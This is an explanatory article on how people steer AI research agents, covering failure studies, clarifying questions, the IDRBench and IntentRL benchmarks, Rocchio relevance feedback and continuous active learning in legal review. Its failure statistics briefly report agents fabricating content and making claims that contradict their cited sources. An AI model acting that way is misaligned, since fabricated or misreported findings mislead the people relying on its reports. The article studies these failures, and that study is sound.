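# Human steering of AI research agents through feedback on their searches

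## Research agents and the questions they are given

A research agent is an AI system that answers a person's question over many steps by planning an approach, searching, reading what it finds and writing a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, mostly under the name "deep research", and people use them for literature reviews, market analysis and other work that takes hours by hand. A run is everything the agent does between receiving a request and delivering its report. The person usually types a few lines at the start and then waits.

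If a person's request leaves something out, or the agent misreads it, the agent can write a competent report that answers the wrong question. Steering is human input, before or during a run, that changes what the agent looks for. It can be as small as an answer to one question or feedback on one document.

### One run, step by step

Research agent products differ in layout, but they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the automation of research. The agent in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has only three tools, for searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns a short list of titles, addresses and snippets. A fetch returns the full text of one page, which is added to a pool *D*. The agent then writes the report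 *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where the request *q* is the person's only input.

Take an invented case. A hospital manager is losing staff and wonders whether a four-day week would help. The run might go like this:

1. The manager types "Does a four-day week reduce staff turnover in hospitals?"
2. The agent writes a plan, splitting the request into sub-questions: what a four-day week is, which employers have tried it, what effects they measured, and what this means for hospitals.
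3. It turns the sub-questions into queries, the words it sends to a search engine. The first is "four-day week trial results".
4. It opens the pages that look promising and takes notes. Nearly all of them cover office firms, and their headline figure is productivity.
5. It writes further queries from what it has just read, such as "four-day week productivity gains". Hospitals come up in one query out of twenty.
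6. It stops and writes the report: six well-cited pages on productivity in offices, then a paragraph suggesting that hospitals might see similar benefits.

The problem began in the plan, which widened "turnover" to "effects" and moved hospitals to the end of the list. Each later query followed sensibly from the pages that earlier queries had returned, and no single step was a blunder.

Larger systems divide the loop among several agents, so the question can be misread at more points. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator agent writes search tasks, each with a query and a short description of what the reader agents should look for. An aggregator merges the readers' notes into a mini-report, and the orchestrator checks what is missing before it issues more tasks or hands over to a writer. If the description mentions effects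 on firms but leaves out turnover, a reader agent can open a page that discusses nurses resigning and skip that paragraph.

Research agents take too many steps for a person to watch them all comfortably. According to Google's product documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 92 steps per run over 800 runs in which agents carried a scientific project from first idea to written report.

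### What the typed request leaves out

Search engine researchers have long distinguished the query from the information need, which is what the person wants to know. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a chapter of the textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives the example of somebody who types "python", which could mean the snake or the programming language. The query is ambiguous, but the person has a definite need and can judge the results against it.

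A research agent adds a second gap between what a person needs and what is searched for. The person turns the need into a request, and the agent then turns the request into dozens of queries. The person sees only the request unless the product also displays the queries.

Decades ago, librarians worked on the problem of turning a need into a question. In *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1967) drew on long taped interviews with specialist librarians. He pointed out that the inquirer has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". He described four levels of question: a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words, a conscious but rambling description, a formal statement, and the "compromised need", which is the question recast to suit what the files can deliver. A good librarian worked back from the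 compromised question towards the earlier levels, whereas a research agent, left to itself, starts searching from the question as typed.

The compromise has probably shrunk since 1967, because nobody has to phrase a request to an agent in catalogue headings. But people still leave out what they take for granted or have not thought of yet. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InterDeepResearch*, list personal insights, contextual knowledge and changing intentions among the things a first query cannot fully capture. The hospital manager's request does not say that the four-day week should mean shorter hours at unchanged pay, rather than the same hours squeezed into four days. It also leaves out that the wards need cover at night and that the manager is worried about losing nurses, not clerical staff.

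So the agent can end up on the wrong question in two ways, and *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has a separate category for each. The agent may misunderstand an intention that the person stated, as when the plan pushed hospitals to the end, or the request may lack information the agent needs. The difference matters for steering because the person can catch a misunderstanding by glancing at the plan, but missing information has to come from them.

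Sometimes the agent could have worked out the missing part of the request. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks. In one, a user who plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out to short-term visitors wants a quick check of the market first. If local rules forbid renting out a whole home for short stays, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model running at its highest effort setting, noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up the rules.

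### How an early misreading reaches the report

In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced each of 384 failed runs by three research agents back to the earliest error that the agent never corrected. In 65.6% of the runs, that error was in the sub-questions, before any search. It occurred during searching in 24.2% and in the final reasoning in 10.2%. The early errors included misread wording, overlooked clues in the question, and constraints dropped when the agent wrote its sub-questions. If a sub-question names the wrong company, every later search returns good evidence about the wrong company, and nothing in that evidence looks odd.

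The study attributes each failure to its first uncorrected error, which favours early stages and pushes the figure up. Its questions also had short, fixed answers, so the results provide little direct evidence about long reports.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes only 10.55% of the failures in about 1,000 long reports to misunderstood requirements, compared with 16.30% to gathering too little information and 18.95% to fabricated content. On this account, agents mostly understand the task but handle the evidence badly. But before the test, seven experts had expanded every request to specify scope, length and format, which is help most users don't have. The 10.55% looks more like the misunderstanding that remains after someone has carefully stated the need, and on that reading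 the two studies do not conflict much.

Agents recover from some mistakes. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained errors. The same study found that anchoring on an early candidate and misreading a constraint were less common than gaps in evidence or failed searches, but runs containing them were more likely to fail. It is not safe to rely on the agent to catch such errors. Fei and colleagues found that, in all eight combinations of model and software, the agents did not reliably check their output against their findings or "question whether the path they took was sound".

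### Relevance, precision, recall and alignment

A document is relevant if it addresses the information need. Containing the words of the query is not enough, as *Evaluation in information retrieval* stresses. Two measures follow from this. Precision is the share of what the search found that is relevant, and recall is the share of what is relevant that the search found:

precision = relevant documents found / all documents found

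recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

Suppose the hospital agent opens 40 pages. Eight are about shorter weeks and hospital staff leaving, and the other 32 are about productivity in offices. The web has 20 pages of the first kind in total, so precision is 8/40, or 20%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%. But if the same 40 pages are scored against the question the agent was in effect pursuing, whether a four-day week raises productivity in offices, precision rises to 80%. An agent that grades its results against its own sub-questions will therefore rate the search as successful.

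The two measures conflict, since a search that returns everything has perfect recall but very low precision. With an ordinary search engine, low precision means the user has to sort through irrelevant results. A research agent does this sorting for the user, but the irrelevant results also influence its next round of queries.

Alignment with the question is how much of what the person wanted answered the research covers. It resembles recall, but is measured over the parts of the person's need instead of over documents. If the manager needs to know whether turnover falls, among which staff, and how the wards would cover the missing shifts, a report that answers only the first question has low alignment even if every sentence in it is true. Standard ways of grading reports can miss this. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* scores a report on grounding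 in its sources, consistency across them, and completeness, but it measures completeness against *q*, the typed request, so the agent's score doesn't drop for missing something the manager needed but left out of *q*.

### The wrong question, a poor search and a false answer

The manager's report could disappoint in three ways. The agent might answer the wrong question, as in the run above, with accurate and well-sourced pages about offices. It might search poorly for the right question, for example by repeatedly sending "four-day week hospital turnover" and never trying "nurse retention" or "shift length", the terms used in much of the research. Or it might find the right study and misreport it, writing that resignations halved when the study found a fall in the number of nurses thinking of leaving.

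Checking the citations exposes a false answer, but it doesn't help when the agent has answered the wrong question, as in the office report, whose citations are good. Steering helps mainly when the agent is pursuing the wrong question. It can also improve a poor search when the person knows a term that the agent lacks. It does little to correct a false answer, which has to be caught by verification.

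Counts from Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of how common three problems are in strong agents. They split 77 tasks into components and recorded a deduction wherever a component fell short of full marks. Across four high-scoring configurations, 16.5 deductions per 100 components came from unmet needs that the user had not stated, 7.6 from items that were missing or did not fit the user's conditions, and 19.4 from claims that went beyond or contradicted the cited page. Most of these deductions were small. Another 11.3 came from faults in the finished files, such as inconsistent numbers.

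In a little over half of the cases behind the 16.5 figure, the agent had found the missing point but failed to report it properly, so better-directed searching would not have helped. On the other hand, the benchmark's creators counted only unstated needs that any reasonable user would have. Those might include the manager's night shifts, but not a private worry about next year's budget.

### Where the manager can step in

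The manager has five kinds of opening:

| Moment | What the manager does | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Answers a question about which staff matter, or edits the plan | Puts turnover among ward staff at the top of the plan |
| On documents | Marks a study of nurse resignations as relevant and an office trial as irrelevant | Shifts its next queries towards the first and away from the second |
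| On terms and directions | Supplies "nurse retention" and strikes out productivity | Searches a body of research it had missed |
| During the run | Interrupts after the third page about offices | Drops that line with most of the run still to go |
| After a draft | Objects that the report barely mentions hospitals | Searches again for the missing part |

Marking documents is the oldest of these, and search researchers call it relevance feedback. Commercial products now offer many of the options in the table. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes clarifying questions, a plan that the user can edit, a choice of websites, and interruption at any time. Google offers plan review, which is off unless the developer turns it on, and follow-up questions once the report is finished.

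People who use research agents a lot seem to want to redirect them while they work. Pan and colleagues observed eight frequent users, and all eight wished they could do this. One said of a run that had left the intended path, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". However, eight enthusiasts talking to researchers who were building a steering tool are weak evidence about other users, and people who wish for a control may not use it every day.

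The practical question is how much each minute of a person's attention improves alignment. Spending ten seconds on the results of each of 80 queries would take the manager over 13 minutes, in a run that may itself last 20. The manager might as well spend that time doing part of the research. One minute spent on the plan affects all 80 queries, while a minute spent after query 60 affects only the last 20. But the earliest minute is not automatically the best one, because the manager knows least at the start. The difference between shorter hours and compressed hours may only become apparent when the first pages come back, and Taylor observed that the need itself changes as information arrives.

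Instead of steering, the manager can ignore the run, skim the draft and submit a better request for another one to three dollars. This requires a second wait and some reading. Any form of steering has to improve on this to be worth the interruption.

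## Settling the question before the run starts

The hospital manager can correct the question before the agent searches by writing a fuller request, answering the agent's clarifying questions, or checking its plan. Clarifying questions are about scope, emphasis or purpose.

The manager could have prevented most of the trouble in the invented run with a fuller request: "Does a four-day week, with shorter hours at the same pay, cut resignations among ward nurses, and how do hospitals that try it cover nights?" But a manager who hasn't noticed that "four-day week" has two meanings won't think to say which one they mean.

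An agent can raise the point in a clarifying question, but only if it has noticed it. If it has confidently misread the request, it has no reason to ask. The plan is then the better safeguard, though the manager still has to notice, without any prompt, that night cover is missing from a tidy list of sub-questions.

### What the products do before a run

In ChatGPT, OpenAI offers both clarifying questions and an editable plan. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes a further step after the questions, in which a second model merges the request and the answers into a longer prompt for the research model. The guide's sample instructions tell the rewriting model to leave open whatever the person left open rather than invent a preference. The manager's agent would then research both kinds of four-day week, which is safe, but much of the effort goes to the kind the manager didn't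 mean. Developers who call the research model directly have to build these steps themselves, because the model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives".

Google uses a research plan to settle the question. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user submits a prompt, Gemini writes a plan, and the user clicks "Edit plan" or "Start research". Developers can let people revise the plan over several rounds. In Google's example, the person asks for more on how Google's chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on the chips' history.

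Microsoft's Researcher agent may ask questions while it forms its plan, before it starts the research. Microsoft intends these questions to settle both content and format, and tells users that they can answer or just say "Go ahead". Perplexity's *What's new in Advanced Deep Research* announces clarifying questions for broad queries. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes a process in which the user turns research on and asks, and Claude starts work without asking questions or presenting a plan to approve.

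The companies also disagree about how much to write at the start. OpenAI recommends on its Academy site that users state the goal, scope, timeframe and output format. Google advises "Don't overthink it" in *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, because the user can still change the plan. That is reasonable for people who read the plan, but a careless request can waste a whole run in a product that starts immediately.

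### Good and bad clarifying questions

A question is worth asking if different answers would send the agent to different pages, the person can answer it, and the agent can't find the answer for itself. Here are some that an agent might put to the manager:

| Question | Good or bad | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean shorter hours for the same pay, or the same hours in four longer days? | Good | The two have separate bodies of research, and the request fits both |
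| Which staff are you most worried about losing? | Good | "Ward nurses" leads to research on nurse retention |
| Are you deciding whether to try this, or how to run it? | Good | The first needs evidence on resignations, the second needs rosters and costs |
| Are you interested in staff turnover? | Bad | The manager has already said so |
| Have any hospitals tried a four-day week? | Bad | The agent should look this up |
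| Would you like a thorough report? | Bad | Nobody says no, and the searches stay the same |
| Should I focus on productivity or on wellbeing? | Bad | Neither option is turnover |
| Which wards, shifts, countries, years and budget should I assume? | Bad | The manager has to do five pieces of work, some of them pointless |

Whether to choose productivity or wellbeing is the most dangerous of the bad questions because it looks reasonable. A manager in a hurry will pick one, and the agent will treat the answer as an instruction.

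Even a good question takes up the person's time. A rough rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent would otherwise guess wrong, *L* is what a wrong guess costs the person, and *c* is the cost of reading the question and answering it. Suppose the agent would pick the wrong kind of four-day week 30% of the time, and the mistake would cost the manager 25 minutes in wasted reading and a second run. Asking saves 7.5 minutes on average and takes perhaps half a minute. A question about whether to use tables fails the test, since a wrong guess takes about a minute to fix. The difficulty is in estimating *p*, which an overconfident agent will set too low. Rules for pausing during a run face the same trade-off.

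### How much the answers help

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what research agents gain from being able to ask questions. The researchers took 100 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, from the existing DeepResearch Bench test set and paired each with a report. Many of the requests were long and detailed, so a language model shortened each one by 10% to 90%. One original asked for study notes on the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text, and its bearing on work, business, marriage, parenting and emotional wellbeing. The short version mentions only its "relevance in various aspects of life". The reports stayed the same and served as references.

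Seven models, all from 2025, did every task twice in the same research software, once alone and once with permission to ask the user questions. In the second case, a model could choose to use up to five clarification turns, each with one or two questions. One turn was available while planning, three while researching and one before writing. GPT-5.1 answered as a simulated user and could read the reference report. Its instructions were to guide the agent towards "a final report as similar as possible to the expected report" and to keep each answer under 50 words.

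The alignment score is the average of five measures, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first compares whole reports by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

similarity = (1 + cos(reference, report)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so unrelated texts still score 50. Three more measures compare sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks, and count two passages as a match if their similarity is at least 0.8. Recall is the share of the reference that has a match in the agent's report, and precision is the share of the agent's report that has a match in the reference. Each of the three measures is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the fifth measure, a model derives 8 to 20 aspects from the original long request, and GPT-4.1 grades how well the agent's report covers each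 one relative to the reference.

| Model | Score without questions | Gain with questions | Turns used, of 5 | Tasks better | Tasks worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 3.37 | 1.32 | 63 | 24 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 75.51 | 4.96 | 1.93 | 77 | 18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.45 | 6.43 | 3.41 | 72 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 5.29 | 2.70 | 74 | 23 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 67.55 | 7.97 | 1.08 | 77 | 16 |
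| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 5.71 | 3.10 | 65 | 31 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 54.81 | 10.96 | 4.62 | 93 | 6 |

Alignment rose by 6.39 points on average, with a 95% interval of 5.09 to 7.82. Across the 700 pairs of runs, it improved in 74.4%, fell in 19.9% and changed by no more than half a point in the rest. Models that scored lower on their own tended to gain more, presumably because they had more room to improve.

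Asking more often didn't reliably bring a larger gain. Grok-4.1-Fast gained almost 8 points from about one turn, while Qwen3-235B gained less than 6 from three. On the English tasks, each turn involved reading roughly 100 to 200 words and writing 75 to 95. If a person needs three minutes per turn, Grok's 8 points would take about three minutes and Llama's 11 points about 14.

The interval covers variation between tasks, but not between repeated runs of the same task, which can be considerable. In two of the study's side experiments, Grok-4.1-Fast did the same 30 tasks under what look like identical conditions and averaged 72.89 in one and 74.68 in the other. Scores on single tasks must vary more than that, so chance probably accounts for some of the 19.9% that got worse and some of the improvements. The average gain is too large and too consistent across models for chance to explain.

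### When to ask

Feng and colleagues also restricted two of the models to asking at a single stage, again on 30 tasks:

| When the agent asked | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| While planning | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| While researching | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Asking at all stages gave the highest average, but planning was the best single stage for asking with both models, even though it allowed one turn, compared with three for research. For Llama-4-Maverick, that one turn produced about 90% of the gain from asking at all stages, which strongly supports settling the question early.

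The case is weaker for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Its planning turn delivered only 44% of the full gain, and planning's half-point lead over research is smaller than the difference between Grok's two averages. Perhaps Llama's first plan was so far off that the first answer fixed most of what an answer could, while Gemini began with a decent plan and needed some evidence before it could ask anything useful. If so, better agents should still ask at the start but have more to gain from later questions.

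### A user who has read the answer

All of these scores measure closeness to one reference report. The simulated user can read that report, so its guidance may raise the scores by revealing what the report contains.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user was handing over content from the reference. On the English tasks, the longest string of words an answer shared with the reference averaged under five words. GPT-5.5 classified 97.91% of all answers as statements of preference and 2.09% as giving away findings or conclusions. Scores also barely changed when the simulated user was given only a summary a tenth to a fifth as long as the reference. So there was little copying, but the preferences came from the reference. If the reference has a section on marriage, the simulated user says marriage should be covered, and a report that covers it scores higher.

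Unlike the simulated user, a real manager has no finished report in mind and may not know which parts of the subject matter most. Real people are also easier to mislead, because the simulated user is instructed to ignore misleading options and to steer the agent back to the main theme when it asks about something minor. If the agent offered it a choice between productivity and wellbeing, it would ask for turnover instead. The benchmark therefore probably understates the damage that bad questions do.

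The aspect measure is less circular than the others, because its list of aspects comes from the original request, and it comes closest of the five to measuring alignment with the question. It rose for every model, by 5.9 points on average, but mostly for the weaker ones. Llama-4-Maverick went from 53.06 to 66.53, and GPT-5.1 only from 95.61 to 96.79, because GPT-5.1 had already covered nearly everything in the original request when given only the shortened one. Newer models may have even less to gain on tasks like these, where a well-informed reader can guess most of the missing detail. They would still need to be told that the manager is worried about nurses and not clerical staff.

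In a small check, two people answered Gemini-2.5-Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.25 without feedback, 76.76 with human feedback and 78.42 with simulated feedback. Human feedback produced about three-quarters of the gain from simulated feedback, which is encouraging, though ten tasks are very few. The two people were also answering about somebody else's requests. Feng and colleagues report that they did not see the simulated answers, but not whether they had read the reference reports. If they had, the check has the same circularity as the main experiment. If they hadn't, it is better evidence, because their guesses about what a user would want still moved the reports towards the reference.

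IDRBench shows that agents can use short answers, and that a few such answers can noticeably change the report. The 6.39 points are best read as an optimistic estimate for a person who knows exactly which report they want. The benchmark doesn't score accuracy, so it can't show whether the reports became more accurate. It also leaves out an obvious comparison with an agent that works alone from the original long request.

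### Training an agent to ask first

Models normally learn to answer requests, and asking well is a separate skill. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the person before a separate research agent starts. The training data came from only 50 DeepResearch Bench requests and the criteria for grading their reports:

1. A language model strips the explicit constraints out of each request and keeps them as a list of things the user wants. It adds wants that the grading criteria imply and that no search could settle, such as the angle the user prefers.
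2. Another model arranges the wants as a graph of multiple-choice questions, in which some questions open up only after a particular answer. In a request about how certain firms use AI, the question about recruiting and training staff comes up only if the user cares about internal strategy more than products.
3. Each path through the graph stands for a different user. The 50 requests yield 371 paths, which a model writes out as 2,347 turns of dialogue.
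4. In the first stage of training, the small model practises on these dialogues. It earns a reward for asking about a want that is open at that point in the graph.
5. The trained model then questions a simulated user, and its own dialogues, mistakes included, go into the training data. The second stage starts again from the original Qwen model, uses both sets of dialogues and adds penalties.

The reward for an acceptable question is

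*R* = 2*s* + *f*

where *s* is the similarity between the question and the closest open want. The format score *f* is 1 if the model asks one thing, 0.5 if it asks two and 0 if it asks more. A single question with a similarity of 0.8 earns 2.6, and the same question buried among three earns 1.6. When the model repeats itself, drifts off topic or merely restates the request, the reward becomes −2*P* + *f*, where *P* is the penalty. A first repetition has a penalty of 2, so a single repeated question earns −3, and further repetitions cost more.

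After the first stage alone, the model asked good opening questions but kept returning to the same point even when the user had called it redundant. The penalties addressed this fault. After the second stage, 36.44% of questions matched something the user wanted, up from 22.89%.

Luo and colleagues tested the trained model, IntentRL, on 50 other requests, which they had shortened in the same way. It asked questions for nine turns, and a larger model then rewrote the dialogue as a fuller request for the research agent. The questions covered 27.49% of what the simulated user wanted, compared with 6.96% for a stand-in for ChatGPT's clarifying step, built from OpenAI's published instructions and the older model GPT-4.1. Nearly two-thirds of IntentRL's questions still missed what the user wanted.

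The reports improved with all four research agents in the test:

| Research agent | No questions | Agent's own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.62 | 40.26 | 44.86 |
| Gemini | 39.41 | – | 45.27 |
| Qwen | 39.39 | 40.72 | 43.65 |
| Tavily | 39.42 | – | 42.14 |

In Luo and colleagues' tests, clarification most helped OpenAI's agent, which had scored lowest without clarifying questions. This gives little support to their conclusion that stronger research agents benefit more from clarification. It is consistent with IDRBench, where weaker models also tended to gain more.

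IntentRL's evaluation is also circular, because IntentRL learned what to ask from grading criteria and the test then graded reports by criteria of the same kind. Results on two other benchmarks are somewhat reassuring. On Rigorous Bench, whose subjects are largely different, quality scores rose by about two to three points. On PDR-Bench, which pairs tasks with profiles of real users, personalisation scores rose with every agent, for example from 6.52 to 7.06 with Gemini. Qwen's built-in questions, by contrast, lowered its personalisation score on PDR-Bench from 5.73 to 4.59, so a clarifying step can make results worse.

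Nine turns is also a lot for a user who wanted to type one line and leave. With three turns, the questions covered 14.24% of what the user wanted, about half as much as with nine, but a larger share of the questions were on target. Going from nine turns to twelve lowered the report score. All of these dialogues had a fixed length and a simulated user who never gave up, so they don't show how many questions real people would tolerate.

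Luo and colleagues ran the comparison that IDRBench left out. Reports from the original long requests scored 45.21 without any questions, while the best score from a shortened request was 45.27, after nine turns of questions. The comparison is loose because the two figures may come from different research agents, but it suggests that the questions mostly recovered what the shortening had removed. A manager who already knows that the report should be about ward nurses and shorter hours can say so in one sentence, which is much quicker than waiting for the agent to ask. Questions also raised the score for the long requests from 45.21 to 46.76, and that smaller gain is probably closer to what they offer someone who has already written a careful request.

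## Marking documents as relevant or irrelevant

The manager may not know how to describe the studies that would help, but can usually recognise one. Relevance feedback uses this ability by letting the person's marks on one set of results change the next search. Researchers developed the method in the 1960s for systems that matched words.

### Documents and queries as lists of weights

Those systems represented every document and every query as a vector, a list of numbers with one weight for each term. A term missing from a document had a weight of 0. Otherwise, the weight rose with how often the document used the term and fell with the number of documents that contained it, because a word that appears in every document does little to distinguish them.

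To score a document, the system multiplies each weight in the query by the document's weight for the same term and adds up the results:

score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₜ*d*ₜ

With only four terms, in the order four-day week, hospital, turnover and productivity, the manager's query is (1, 1, 1, 0). A typical study of hospital staff turnover, with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1), scores 2.3. A typical office trial, with weights (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.9), scores 1.0.

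### Rocchio's formula

The standard way to change the query comes from J. J. Rocchio, whose reasoning Salton and Buckley (1990) set out in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*. If somebody already knew which documents were relevant, the best query would be the mean of the relevant documents minus the mean of the irrelevant ones. For a query of a given length, that choice makes the gap between the average scores of the two groups as wide as possible. Nobody has the full list before searching, so the formula uses the documents judged so far and keeps the old query as an anchor:

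new query = α × old query + β × mean of relevant documents − γ × mean of irrelevant documents

The three multipliers set how much each part counts, and a common choice is α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15. Suppose the manager marks a few documents of each kind, and their means match the two typical documents above:

| Term | Old query | Added for relevant documents | Subtracted for irrelevant ones | New query |
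|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day week | 1 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 1.465 |
| Hospital | 1 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.450 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 | 1.45 |
| Turnover | 1 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 | 1.66 |
| Productivity | 0 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | −0.06, set to 0 |

"Turnover" now has the largest weight. The weight for "productivity" comes out slightly negative, and the system sets it to zero so that a good hospital study doesn't lose points for mentioning productivity in passing.

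With only these four terms, the marks make little difference. The typical hospital study now scores 3.54 and the typical office trial 1.48, which is almost the same ratio as before. The benefit comes mainly from terms that the manager never typed. Suppose the relevant documents also contain "nurse", with a mean weight of 0.7, and the office trials never do. The new query then includes "nurse" with a weight of 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. A study of why nurses resign might never mention a four-day week or turnover, but have weights of 0.8 for "hospital" and 0.9 for "nurse". Its score would rise from 0.8, below the office trials, to 1.63, above them. Without "nurse" in the new query, it would reach only 1.16.

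This is also why the formula needs at least one relevant document. If the first results are all office trials and the manager marks them all irrelevant, the new query is (0.865, 1, 0.985, 0). It contains no new words, so the next results will look much like the last.

When there are only a few marks, a single mistake can also distort the query. If the manager marks three documents as relevant and one is an office trial clicked by accident, the relevant mean for "productivity" rises from 0.1 to 0.37. The term then enters the new query with a weight of 0.14, although the manager wanted to remove it.

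### What one round of marking gains

Salton and Buckley tested twelve feedback methods on six document collections with known relevance judgements. For each query, the system ran a first search, looked up the judgements for the top 15 results and built a new query from them. The score was precision averaged over recall levels of 25%, 50% and 75%.

The best method was a simpler relative of Rocchio's formula called Ide dec-hi. It adds the weights of all the relevant documents without averaging them, and subtracts only the highest-ranked irrelevant document. The results for five of the collections were:

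| Collection | Documents | Average terms per query | Score before | Score after, Ide dec-hi | Gain, Ide dec-hi | Gain, Rocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACM | 3,204 | 10.8 | 0.146 | 0.270 | 86% | 75% |
| CISI | 1,460 | 28.3 | 0.118 | 0.174 | 47% | 19% |
| CRAN | 1,398 | 9.2 | 0.116 | 0.301 | 160% | 156% |
| INSPEC | 12,684 | 15.6 | 0.137 | 0.214 | 56% | 33% |
| MED | 1,033 | 10.1 | 0.335 | 0.631 | 88% | 68% |

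The average gain was 87% for Ide dec-hi and about 70% for Rocchio. The sixth collection, whose documents and queries were unusually short, also gained over 100% once the researchers ignored how often each term occurred. These are large gains for 15 judgements, which might take a person two or three minutes if they can judge from titles and abstracts. But most of the starting scores were low. On CRAN, precision rose from about 12% to 30%, so most of what the searcher read would still have been irrelevant. The collections were also tiny compared with the web.

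Short queries gained most from feedback, and CISI, which had the longest queries, gained least. Clarifying questions also add less to a request that is already detailed. Salton and Buckley also suggest that feedback works better when the relevant documents are similar. The manager's relevant documents may not be, because studies of nurses resigning and guides to covering night shifts use different words. An average of the two kinds of document may match neither very well, so it makes sense to keep separate marks for each sub-question.

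Marking documents as irrelevant helped when those marks counted for less than the marks on relevant documents. Rocchio's formula did best with a weight of 0.75 on relevant documents (β) and 0.25 on irrelevant ones (γ), and did worse when it ignored irrelevant documents or weighted both kinds equally. The Ide method's average gain fell from 87% to 68% when it subtracted every irrelevant document instead of only the top-ranked one. This is probably because relevant documents have something in common, while irrelevant ones can be irrelevant in many different ways. The manager should therefore spend most of their effort finding relevant documents, and reject perhaps one irrelevant document near the top of the results.

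All these scores leave out the documents that the searcher has already judged. The new query is built to resemble the relevant ones, so they rise to the top of the next ranking. If a hospital study moves from eighth place to first, measured precision improves, but the manager has already read the study. Salton and Buckley removed all 15 judged documents from the collection, relevant or not, and then scored the old and new queries on the rest. This lowers both scores but makes the comparison fair.

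Research agents run into this problem outside the laboratory. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analysed 26,482 runs of one agent and found that 54.9% of the documents it opened came back in a later search. These repeats ranked first 44.3% of the time. From the eighth search onwards, fewer than four of the top ten results were new. A query built to resemble the manager's favourite studies would probably return even more repeats, unless the software filters out pages the agent has already read.

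### Continuous active learning

Lawyers use relevance feedback on a much larger scale. In a lawsuit, one side can require the other to hand over every document on a topic, and there may be only one such document in every 300 emails. Continuous active learning finds them in a loop:

1. A simple keyword search supplies the first batch of documents.
2. A reviewer marks each one as relevant or irrelevant.
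3. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, trains on all the marks so far and scores every document that the reviewer hasn't seen.
4. The reviewer marks the highest-scoring batch.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until new batches contain too few relevant documents to justify the effort. (Estimating what the review has missed is a separate problem.)

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman tested this loop in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. They used eight review tasks, four from a public evaluation exercise and four from real legal matters. A simulated reviewer repeated the marks that people or earlier systems had given the same documents, including the mistakes. Each batch contained 1,000 documents.

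The two rival methods train a classifier first and then have the reviewer work down its final ranking. One trains it on random documents, and the other mostly on documents the classifier is least certain about. The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to mark, including training documents, to find 75% of the relevant ones. The rivals' counts are based on stopping training at the best possible moment, which nobody could know in practice.

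| Task | Documents | Relevant | Continuous active learning | Least certain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football and gambling | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 85 |
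| Legal matter B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Continuous active learning needed the fewest judgements in six tasks and tied in the other two, even though hindsight was used to choose when its rivals stopped training. Without hindsight, the rivals could need far more judgements. On the prepay task, the least-certain method would have needed 237,000 if training had stopped after 2,000 documents.

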